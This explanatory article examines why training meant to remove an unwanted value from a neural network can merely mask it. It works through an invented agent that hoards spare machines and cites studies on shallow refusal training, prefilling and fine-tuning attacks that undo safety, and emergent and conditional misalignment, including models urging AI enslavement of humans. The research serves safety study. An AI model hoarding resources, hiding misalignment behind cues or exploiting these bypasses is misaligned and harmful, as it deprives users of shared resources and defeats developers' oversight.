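# Why deliberately removing a learned value can fail in neural networks

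## What removing a value from a neural network would mean

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, and so are the models inside AI agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Training adjusts the weights to give a network knowledge and skills, but it can also produce dispositions that nobody asked for, such as a tendency to agree with the user or hold on to resources. A value is a learned disposition that steers a network's choices towards some outcome across many situations.

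Developers who discover a value they dislike in a network can try to remove it by training the network further or altering its weights directly. Even if the unwanted behaviour disappears from the tests, the value may still influence behaviour outside them, or return after a little more training. It may also rely on the same parts of the network as abilities the developers wanted to keep.

### Weights, training and rewards

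A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes, and that the patterns the network relies on emerge from this process. In an image network, the early layers might learn to detect edges, and deeper layers might learn to detect faces.

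Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training gives the network broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which are sometimes good answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the network instead makes its own attempts. A scoring rule rewards some and penalises others, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind more likely. Because a reward contains no information about why an attempt went well, it can strengthen tendencies that helped only because of the circumstances of training.

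If a conventional program keeps ten machines in reserve, a programmer might be able to remove that behavior by deleting one line of code. In a neural network, the same tendency would come from the combined effect of a great many weights rather than a single line, and most of those weights probably affect other behavior too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, and researchers mostly have to infer a network's values from what it does.

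### An agent that keeps spare computing power

Suppose a company trains an agent to run long data-processing jobs on a shared computer cluster. During training the cluster was crowded and jobs often grew halfway through, so the agent finished more runs when it kept a few machines in reserve, and the rewards reinforced this behavior. The company then moves the agent to a cluster with plenty of machines and jobs of fixed size. The agent still claims more machines than it uses and keeps them until the end, while other people's work waits. Its developers want to remove the value it places on spare machines. When the agent is given the logs of its own runs, it works out that the reserve doesn't help with any of its tasks, and it also asks the developers to remove the value.

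The agent is invented, but a small experiment has shown a similar mechanism. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the network in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward.

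The former means now worked as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls means instrumental goals and ends terminal goals, and uses a simple example to show that confusing them can lead to highly undesirable outcomes in certain environments. A more recent parallel appears in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), where a language-model agent fetched a key and opened a door in every run where the task required it, but was also systematically influenced by objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task. The suggested explanation, that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, is a conjecture.

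### How a value differs from a fact, a skill and a habit of phrasing

The agent with the spare machines has learned that crowded clusters delay jobs, but a network could learn that fact and still keep nothing in reserve. The agent can also forecast how many machines a job will need. This is a capability, meaning something a network can do when someone prompts or trains it to, whether or not it tends to do it. The agent's wording is also distinct from its values. If every plan it writes includes the phrase "leaving some headroom" but it still returns the spare machines to the pool, the phrase is a habit of wording that doesn't reflect a value. Fine-tuning could also remove the phrase while the agent continues to keep machines idle.

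A network shows that it holds a value by giving up other things for it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that prefers red objects and has to pick the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one holds $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A series of such choices measures how strong the preference is. Developers could test the agent in the same way by raising the price of each idle machine until the agent gives it up.

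Their mathematics also brings out a difference between capabilities and tendencies. A standard model from the theory of testing gives the probability that a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steeply it rises. More capability never hurts. For a tendency of strength θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, with a lower limit *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit *b*<sub>u</sub>:

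$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The factor *A* scales the peak to 1. Success now falls off on both sides of a band. An agent with no inclination to hold machines back may fail when a job grows, and one with too much of it starves everybody else. Removing the agent's value can't, then, simply mean that it never again keeps a reserve. The reserve has to follow from the needs of the job. (The researchers tried the model on four tendencies, among them risk aversion and a preference for red or blue, and they count biases and stylistic preferences as tendencies too, so the category is wider than values.)

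Developers can make mistakes when they infer a network's values from its choices. Langosco and colleagues treat this inference as a problem of probability, asking which goal would have made the observed behaviour likely. In another of their games, a network that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. It might have learned to move right or to move towards the tall wall at the end, and it took further experiments to favour the first explanation. The agent's idle machines also have several possible explanations. It might value spare computing power, avoid any risk of finishing late, or resist handing back anything it has received. Developers who choose the wrong explanation will train against the wrong value.

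A more basic dispute is whether language models have values at all in the psychological sense, which *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes as principles that hold across situations and guide trade-offs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models show coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports divergences that challenge the assumption that values are stable across situations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes a position between the two, separating a latent core of values in the weights from the values a model expresses, which shift with context and the model's reasoning.

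A disposition can depend on context and still be a value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that human values are influences on decisions that past rewards built up and particular contexts activate. For removal, the important distinction is between a value's core and its expression, because a change can alter what a model expresses without changing the core.

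### Four tests of removal

Any change that makes a behaviour rarer on the tests used is suppression, whatever happened inside the network. Removal is a stronger claim, and it should survive four tests. Applied to the agent, they are:

1. **Ordinary tests.** On typical jobs the agent hands back the machines it doesn't need.
2. **Every context.** It does the same with unfamiliar software, under a tight deadline and when nobody seems to be watching, and as reliably at the two-hundredth step of a plan as at the first.
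3. **Relearning.** If further training happens to favour reserves again, the agent picks up the old value no faster than an agent that never had it.
4. **Other abilities.** It plans and forecasts as well as before, and still keeps a reserve for a job that will need one.

In these tests, a value has to count as absent when the network behaves like one that never acquired it, and even that network may show the behavior at a rate well above zero. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Before any of that training, the hint already led the two models to the wrong option on 26% and 20% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. Similarly, an agent that had never seen a crowded cluster would presumably sometimes keep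 a machine it didn't need.

Suppose the developers now fine-tune the agent on a thousand jobs from the new cluster, in which every surplus machine is promptly released. The agent stops hoarding on jobs like these. But it may keep a reserve again when it runs on rented machines whose status messages resemble those of the old, crowded cluster, or it may release its machines in the opening lines of a plan and claim them again forty steps later. In either case, the agent would still pass the ordinary tests. The obstacle is masking, in which training suppresses the value but leaves it in place, so it still affects behavior in other contexts or later in an answer.

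The cheating models of He and colleagues show how easily a tester could miss this. The training set had 2,000 questions, 80% of them with a hint, and the researchers designed the models to answer normally when there was no hint. Anyone who tested them only on questions without hints would not have seen the cheating. The researchers knew which cue to look for because they had added it themselves. Developers dealing with a value that arose by accident have to guess the cue, and they can test only a sample of contexts. A pass on this test is therefore provisional, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has become more common.

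An agent might pass in every context anyone thinks to test and still relearn the old value easily. Relearning is the recovery of suppressed material through further training. Suppose the company later gives the agent extra training that includes a few dozen jobs from a crowded cluster. Within fifty such jobs the agent is hoarding everywhere again, whereas an agent that had never learned to hoard needs a thousand. (The numbers are made up.) The gap suggests that the first agent's weights still carried something of the old value. A related term, durability, refers to how well a suppression survives later training, including training on unrelated material.

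The agent that never learned to hoard is what researchers call an oracle model, a comparison network given the same training minus the material to be removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, for example, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean and used as its oracle a model of the same design trained only on English. They found that a network can imitate its oracle's answers almost perfectly and still relearn the removed material faster than the oracle learns it, which is why this test measures speed of recovery as well as answers. An oracle of that size costs little to train, but one for a leading system would require a second training run from scratch, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing such a system at hundreds of millions of dollars. When the target is a value, it is also unclear what training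 to leave out, since the crowded jobs that taught the agent to hoard presumably also taught it a good deal about planning.

Removing a value can damage other abilities because of entanglement, an overlap in weights or internal representations such that changing one disposition or ability changes another. Suppose the developers penalise every idle machine until the agent stops hoarding in all contexts, and further training doesn't bring the hoarding back. The agent might also stop setting anything aside for jobs that are certain to grow, or its forecasts might get worse because forecasting and hoarding used the same internal representations.

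A low rate of bad behaviour can be misleading when abilities suffer. With one treatment, He and colleagues cut the smaller model's rate of following the hint from 72% to under 1%, but its accuracy on questions with a hint was also under 1%. The model had stopped cheating on these questions without becoming able to answer them. On questions without a hint, its accuracy fell from 47% to about 40%.

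### The means of removal, and what researchers have tried to remove

The treatment in that experiment was a form of unlearning, the family of methods that try to make a trained network lose particular knowledge, skills or behaviour without full retraining. Such methods usually work from a forget set, which holds examples of what the network should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. The main means of removal, including ordinary training methods, are these:

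- Fine-tuning on good examples trains the network to imitate the behaviour that should replace the old one, such as logs in which the agent returns its surplus machines.
- Reward training lets the agent run jobs itself, and rewards the runs without needless reserves.
- Gradient ascent on a forget set turns ordinary learning around, so that each adjustment of the weights makes the unwanted examples less likely, usually with ordinary training on a retain set to limit the damage.
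- Editing changes particular weights, or the activations (the signals that pass through the network as it works), after researchers have located those that seem to carry the unwanted behaviour.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several unlearning methods, including all of these except reward training, and gives a limitation for each. Gradient ascent can fail to remove its target or wreck the network, and editing is difficult because the right place to edit is hard to find.

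Most experiments with these methods remove knowledge or a specific behaviour, and very few test anything close to a value. According to Barez and colleagues, unlearning research has focused mainly on privacy and data deletion. Lee and colleagues removed Korean, multiplication and division, and weapons-related knowledge. The hint-following that He and colleagues suppressed is a behaviour with a narrow trigger. Their other test case is closer to a value, since models trained on insecure code then gave harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated questions.

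The keys and chests match the agent's spare machines more closely than any of these, but Langosco and colleagues studied how a wrong goal arises and how to prevent it. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. They did not try to remove the wrong goal from a network that had already acquired it. *Utility Engineering* covers both measuring and controlling a model's values, which makes it one of the few studies aimed at values directly.

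Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning is the right tool for values. They argue that value alignment emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, and that removing targeted knowledge alone cannot reliably change it. They present this as an argument, not an experimental finding, so how far the evidence about knowledge applies to values is still an open question.

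## Changes that reach only the first words of an answer

Language models that refuse harmful requests can have the same fault as an agent that releases its machines at the start of a plan and claims them again later. Researchers have measured this fault at each position in the model's answer.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network takes in the request and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

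$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here π stands for the network, *y*<sub>t</sub> for the token at position *t*, and *y*<sub><t</sub> for the tokens before it. The product is small if any one of its factors is very small, so training can make a bad answer very unlikely by making only its first token or two unlikely and leaving the later factors unchanged.

Suppose a model opens 90% of its replies to some kind of harmful request with a phrase like "Sure, here is". Replies that open this way are harmful 90% of the time, and replies that open with a refusal never are. The overall harmful rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Safety training then cuts the "Sure, here is" opening to 1% of replies and changes nothing else. The harmful rate falls to 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, so a tester who sends a thousand requests sees about nine harmful answers. But anything that brings the opening back to 50%,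 such as an unusual prompt or further training, raises the harmful rate to 45%. If safety training had also cut the chance that this opening leads to a harmful answer from 90% to 5%, the harmful rate would be only 2.5% when the opening returned to 50%.

### Where along the answer safety training acts

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and were the first to test it systematically, though others had already noticed that the effects of fine-tuning fade over the course of an answer. The study used two families of open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, which has only been pre-trained, and a chat version, which has also had safety training.

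The chat models' refusals were very uniform. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then had the base models continue from a refusal opening. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when its answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had already taught these networks how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching them to start one.

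To find out whether it had in fact done so, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. At position *k* it is

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary and "aligned" marks the safety-trained version. The researchers average it over many examples. In the toy case, with only two possible openings, the divergence at the opening is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.10), or about 2.2. After a bad opening it is exactly zero, because training left the two versions identical there.

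The researchers computed the divergence along harmful answers to see what the safety-trained network would do once an answer had already gone wrong. In both families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The Llama chat model's behaviour was consistent with this. It produced a harmful completion 42.1% of the time when the answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first forty.

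### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama chat model further on recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, placing the refusal at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier replies, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

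| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful completions before recovery training | Harmful completions after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence at later positions also rose, and the model's win rate against an older system on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper change was still not durable. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model answered 55.2% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the chat model without recovery training.

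The researchers' other remedy restricts what later fine-tuning can do to the early tokens. They had found that harmful fine-tuning shifts the start of an answer most, and that six updates of the weights were enough to take the chat model from 1.5% to 87.9% harmful answers. So they multiplied the learning signal at each position by a weight:

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})]\big)$$

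In this formula π<sub>θ</sub> is the model during the new training, σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and β<sub>t</sub> sets how strongly the method resists change at position *t*. The weight starts at 1. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the safety-trained model, the weight has fallen to 0.02 if β<sub>t</sub> is 2, but only to 0.89 if β<sub>t</sub> is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

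With this protection, the 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's harmful rate only to 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when every position was held loosely. Holding every position tightly kept the rate to 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn anything new. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The protected runs also began with ten gentle updates, in which the step size rose gradually, so a control experiment tested each measure alone. When the new training data were harmless dialogue summaries, ordinary fine-tuning left the harmful rate at 23.4%. Gentle updates alone lowered it to 3.8%, while protecting the early tokens alone barely changed it (23.1%). With the harmful examples, the rate was 29.1% with protection alone and 89.4% with gentle updates alone. Protecting the first five tokens therefore helps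 most when the new training directly opposes refusal. The damage from harmless training seems to come mainly from oversized first steps, though Qi and colleagues suspect that the opening tokens cause those too.

### Why training stops at the opening

Training may change only the first words of an answer partly because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin with half a harmful recipe. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces bad openings that could be penalized, unless the training deliberately starts from partly bad answers. Human preference data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens, in datasets that were not limited to refusals.

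A mathematical explanation comes from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, even the base model predicts the rest of it well, so there is little error left to learn from. Suppose that beyond some position the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the gradient of its predictions with respect to the weights is then smaller than

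$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the network. If ε is 0.01, the square root is about 0.14, and the later tokens barely move the weights. In two Llama base models the probability did rise sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike, but it levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5 the bound rules nothing out. The theorem makes the direction of the effect plausible without explaining its size, and Lyu and colleagues themselves present the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption.

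In a related result, *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions that determine whether an answer will be harmful, and vanishes beyond them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that weak learning at later positions is inherent in training a network to predict one token after another, whatever the alignment method.

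Several measurements of deeper changes in networks of the same kind count against that stronger claim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports, on a logarithmic scale, how much safety training reduced the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with baseline training and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Even baseline training had some effect deep in the answer, so safety training can be shallow to different degrees.

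*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. Their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety-related requests and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it decides, and the divergence spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. That fits Young's theorem rather well. Training changes the answer up to the point where the outcome is settled, and developers can move that point by changing what the model has to write.

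Writing from left to right may not be the only cause. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studied two diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over repeated rounds. Their safety behaviour was also most sensitive in the first rounds and at the first positions of the answer.

### A few influential tokens and an unnatural target

Researchers have also tried to identify which tokens carry the change. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and safety-trained versions of a Qwen model on harmful questions. They ranked every token by how much more probable the safety-trained version made it, averaged over all positions. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and a comma. Raising the probability of the top 50 tokens throughout an answer reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the same tokens increased the share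 to 41.5%, and doing either to random tokens made hardly any difference.

Pushing a model towards "I" and "cannot" at every step will make most answers harmless whatever the model would otherwise have written, so blocking those tokens is a better test of whether safety depends on them. Blocking them changed the rate by only eight points. The intervention was also on the base model, so it can't show how far the safety-trained version relies on those words.

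Wang and colleagues also used the 50 tokens to protect models during later fine-tuning, and compared their method with the early-token protection of Qi and colleagues. They used newer models and fine-tuned them on data that was 10% harmful. Across six combinations of model and task, models protected by the older method gave harmful answers to between 34.5% and 80% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with between 0% and 29.5% for the new method. In a step-by-step comparison on news classification, holding only the safety tokens in place lowered the harmful rate only slightly, from 73% to 69%. Giving more weight to more important tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding a reference signal that ignores the user's prompt lowered it to 10.5%.

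*EOPSA* (2026) also suggests that divergence is only partly concentrated on safety-related tokens. When a safety-trained teacher model and its student disagreed, tokens about risk, intent or a change of course made up 29.0% of the candidate tokens and 48.3% of the divergence. More than half of the divergence was on other tokens, which *EOPSA* treats as stylistic noise.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are easily lost because they were unnatural for the model to learn. Among a chat model's replies to ordinary requests, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1%. Among replies to harmful requests, the most common opening accounted for over 20%, and in one Llama model half of these replies began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers call such a response an outlier mode, meaning a narrow pattern that is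 improbable under the original model and almost independent of what the user asked.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for the particular request. The model learned both fixed answers almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also gave them to new harmful requests. Judged by the strength of the learning signal in the output layer, learning the fixed refusal (58.6) looked much like learning the unrelated sentence (54.4), while the signal for the specially written replies was far weaker (7.3). They acknowledge that these signals don't separate the effects of a reply's length, its relevance to the request and its familiarity to the model.

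If unnatural targets are the problem, the effects of training on natural ones should last longer. To test this, the researchers trained three base models on 1,000 harmful requests mixed with 9,000 ordinary ones, and then on 10,000 harmless instructions. The natural targets explained why a request was harmful.

| Base model | Fixed refusals: harmful rate before and after harmless training | Natural replies: harmful rate before and after harmless training |
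|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural replies did better in every row, but all three models still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in the end. The improbability of the safety replies also correlated only loosely with how much safety the models lost, at 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting and 0.28 when the researchers pooled the settings. An unnatural target may be one cause of fragile refusals, but it can't be the main one if models lose this much safety with natural targets.

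Zhang and colleagues also tried recovery training like that of Qi and colleagues, with less success. When the training used fixed refusals, the Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to 77.4% of requests even before the harmless training, compared with 41.9% without recovery training. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the unsafe text in the training examples. It may also matter that they started from base models, whereas Qi and colleagues started from a model that already refused reliably.

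### From shallow refusals to shallow changes of value

These experiments are about refusal, a narrow behaviour with stock wording. They don't show that a change to a value would also be limited to the first few tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly notes that the refusal studies are consistent with the view that later training changes responses more readily than knowledge and reasoning, but don't establish that later training affects only style.

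A harmful answer after a bad opening is also weak evidence of a harmful value, because it may show only that the network has the relevant capability and tends to continue whatever text it is given. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on texts about an invented medical world in which certain drugs cause certain outcomes. They removed every text that led from a harmful outcome back to a drug that would produce it. The networks refused direct requests for such drugs, but gave the harmful information in up to 30.6% of cases when the researchers supplied the first word of an answer. The networks had inferred this information from harmless texts about side effects. No one had trained them to value harm, and they had no such value hidden behind their refusals.

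For the agent with the spare machines, the risk of a shallow change depends on which parts of its behaviour the developers train. A refusal is decided in its first words, but the agent decides whether to keep a machine at many points in a run. If the training covers whole runs and penalises idle machines wherever they occur, Young's theorem suggests that the learning signal should reach all these points. If the developers only correct the plans that the agent writes before it starts, the agent may promise to release its machines and then keep them. Even an agent that recognises the problem may not act on it. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes reasoning models (which write out their thinking before they answer) whose tendency to refuse fell sharply as the reasoning began, including when they had recognised the risk.

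The developers could check for this with the same divergence measure. They would take logs of old runs in which the agent hoarded, cut them off at various steps, and compare the probabilities that the original and retrained networks assign to the next action. A divergence near zero at step forty would mean that the training had not reached that far. A high divergence would be harder to interpret because the measure gives only the size of a change. The agent might have stopped valuing spare machines, or it might only describe its claims on them differently. The logs also cover only situations the agent encountered in those runs, so the check can't detect a surviving value that affects behavior only in response to a cue missing from the logs.

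## Changes that hold only in familiar contexts

Training can affect every step of an answer and still change behaviour only in some situations. After fine-tuning on jobs from the new cluster, the agent with the spare machines may have learned always to return machines it doesn't need, or to return them only when the status messages look like the new cluster's. Both rules fit the training equally well, because the status messages look alike in all of those jobs. An agent that follows the second rule still has its old disposition and keeps spare machines when the messages look different.

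Only experiments can show which kind of rule a network learns. In the most detailed ones, researchers trained language models to misbehave, then tried to correct them with methods that developers use in practice.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

The misbehaviour in these experiments is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes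 claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

To measure this, the researchers asked the model eight open questions. Five were about what it would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, what it thought of women and men, and what philosophical thoughts it had about humans and AI. The other three came from users who were bored, wanted to make money quickly or were fed up with a husband. GPT-4o then judged many answers to each question for harm and coherence. After discarding incoherent answers, the researchers counted 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

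Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters more than the code itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) looks for the cause in features inside the network, which are relevant to entanglement.

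Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. It is therefore not quite a value, though it is closer to one than refusal is.

Even in the original experiments, the amount of misalignment depended on context. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string (a piece of text inside computer code), misaligned answers became more common in every group of insecure-code models, including weaker models that had seemed fine on the plain questions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 15,000 sequences full of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. That model gave the most misaligned answers when the question had the same layout as the training data.

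### Mixing bad examples with good ones

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common countermeasures remove emergent misalignment or leave it to appear only when the prompt contains cues resembling the original bad training data. They call the second outcome conditional misalignment. They studied mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding prompts during training that excuse the bad behaviour. The results vary too much in size to summarise with one figure.

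Most of the experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers asked each model the same eight questions 100 times each, usually with three separately trained copies of the model, which makes 2,400 answers per condition. GPT-4o again scored the answers. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, and excluded answers that were incoherent or mostly code.

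The main cue was a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. It told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The prompt didn't mention security or harm, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

In the mixing experiments, the researchers combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in a single training set. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it. GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time with the cue and less than 2.1% of the time without it.

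The proportion of insecure code made little difference. At 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate with the cue was 25.0%, only slightly higher than at 20%, and its rate without the cue was still under 0.4%. A small share of good conversations was enough to nearly eliminate bad answers to plain questions, but even a large share did little to reduce them when questions were formatted to look like code. This is probably because the good and bad examples looked so different that the network could fit both by behaving one way in conversations and another way around code. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different company, showed the same pattern.

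Results on single questions were less predictable than the average. On the question about GPT-4o's wish, the rate with the cue was higher for some intermediate mixtures than for mixtures with more insecure code. The researchers trained six copies at three of the mixing levels to check that this wasn't chance. A developer therefore can't assume that less bad data makes a model safer on every question.

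The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and a recipe contained poison if and only if the dish was fish or seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of the three questions below.

| Version of the question with a sea-related cue | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Making a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
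| Choosing historical figures for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly, and when the share of poisonous recipes was higher, it also gave some misaligned answers to plain questions.

Mixing is strictly a form of prevention, since the network sees the good examples while it learns the bad behaviour. The results still matter for removal because an accidental value may well come from a small, distinctive part of a large training set. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real training data come from many teams and suppliers, often in different formats, so a faulty batch could easily carry its own cue. A network trained on such data could have a disposition that depends on that cue before anybody tries to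 remove it.

### Training on good examples afterwards

In the experiment closest to removal, Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, which made it broadly misaligned, and then fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when the prompt included the coding cue, but the researchers describe this as ten times the rate without the cue.

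Both rates are based on very few misaligned answers, since 0.41% of 2,400 is about ten and a tenth of that is one. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report the rate without the cue as 0%, or as 0.1% for a single trained copy. In the copy they examined more closely, the misaligned answers with the cue came mainly from two of the eight questions. The evidence that some misalignment remains is stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because the pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a second set of benign data, and with several other coding-related prompts.

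Comparing odds helps show how this differs from mixing. The odds of a misaligned answer are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one. A cue that raises the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.86, which is about a sevenfold increase.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned without a coding cue | Misaligned with one | Effect of the cue on the odds |
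|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | about 7 times |
| 20% insecure code mixed with conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% | more than 70 times |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 10 times |

Compared with the untreated model, mixing made the cue far more important, while later training left its relative effect roughly the same and cut the rates with and without it by more than 99% each. On these figures, later training weakened GPT-4o's misalignment everywhere rather than mainly teaching the model to hide it outside coding contexts. The remaining misalignment was easiest to see with the cue. The comparison is rough because the 65% comes from earlier tests, whose coding prompts may have differed, and because the last row depends on so few answers. If the true rate without the cue was 0.1%, the factor in that row would be about four.

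*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) also supports the view that further training can remove most of the problem. Its experiments used distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The students were misaligned and the teacher was aligned. Distillation brought the misalignment close to zero, even when the training text consisted of 800 of the examples that had originally misaligned the student. The tests covered medical and financial tasks, the same fields as the bad training data, so they included at least the most obvious cue. They could still have missed others, and whether such repairs last is a separate question.

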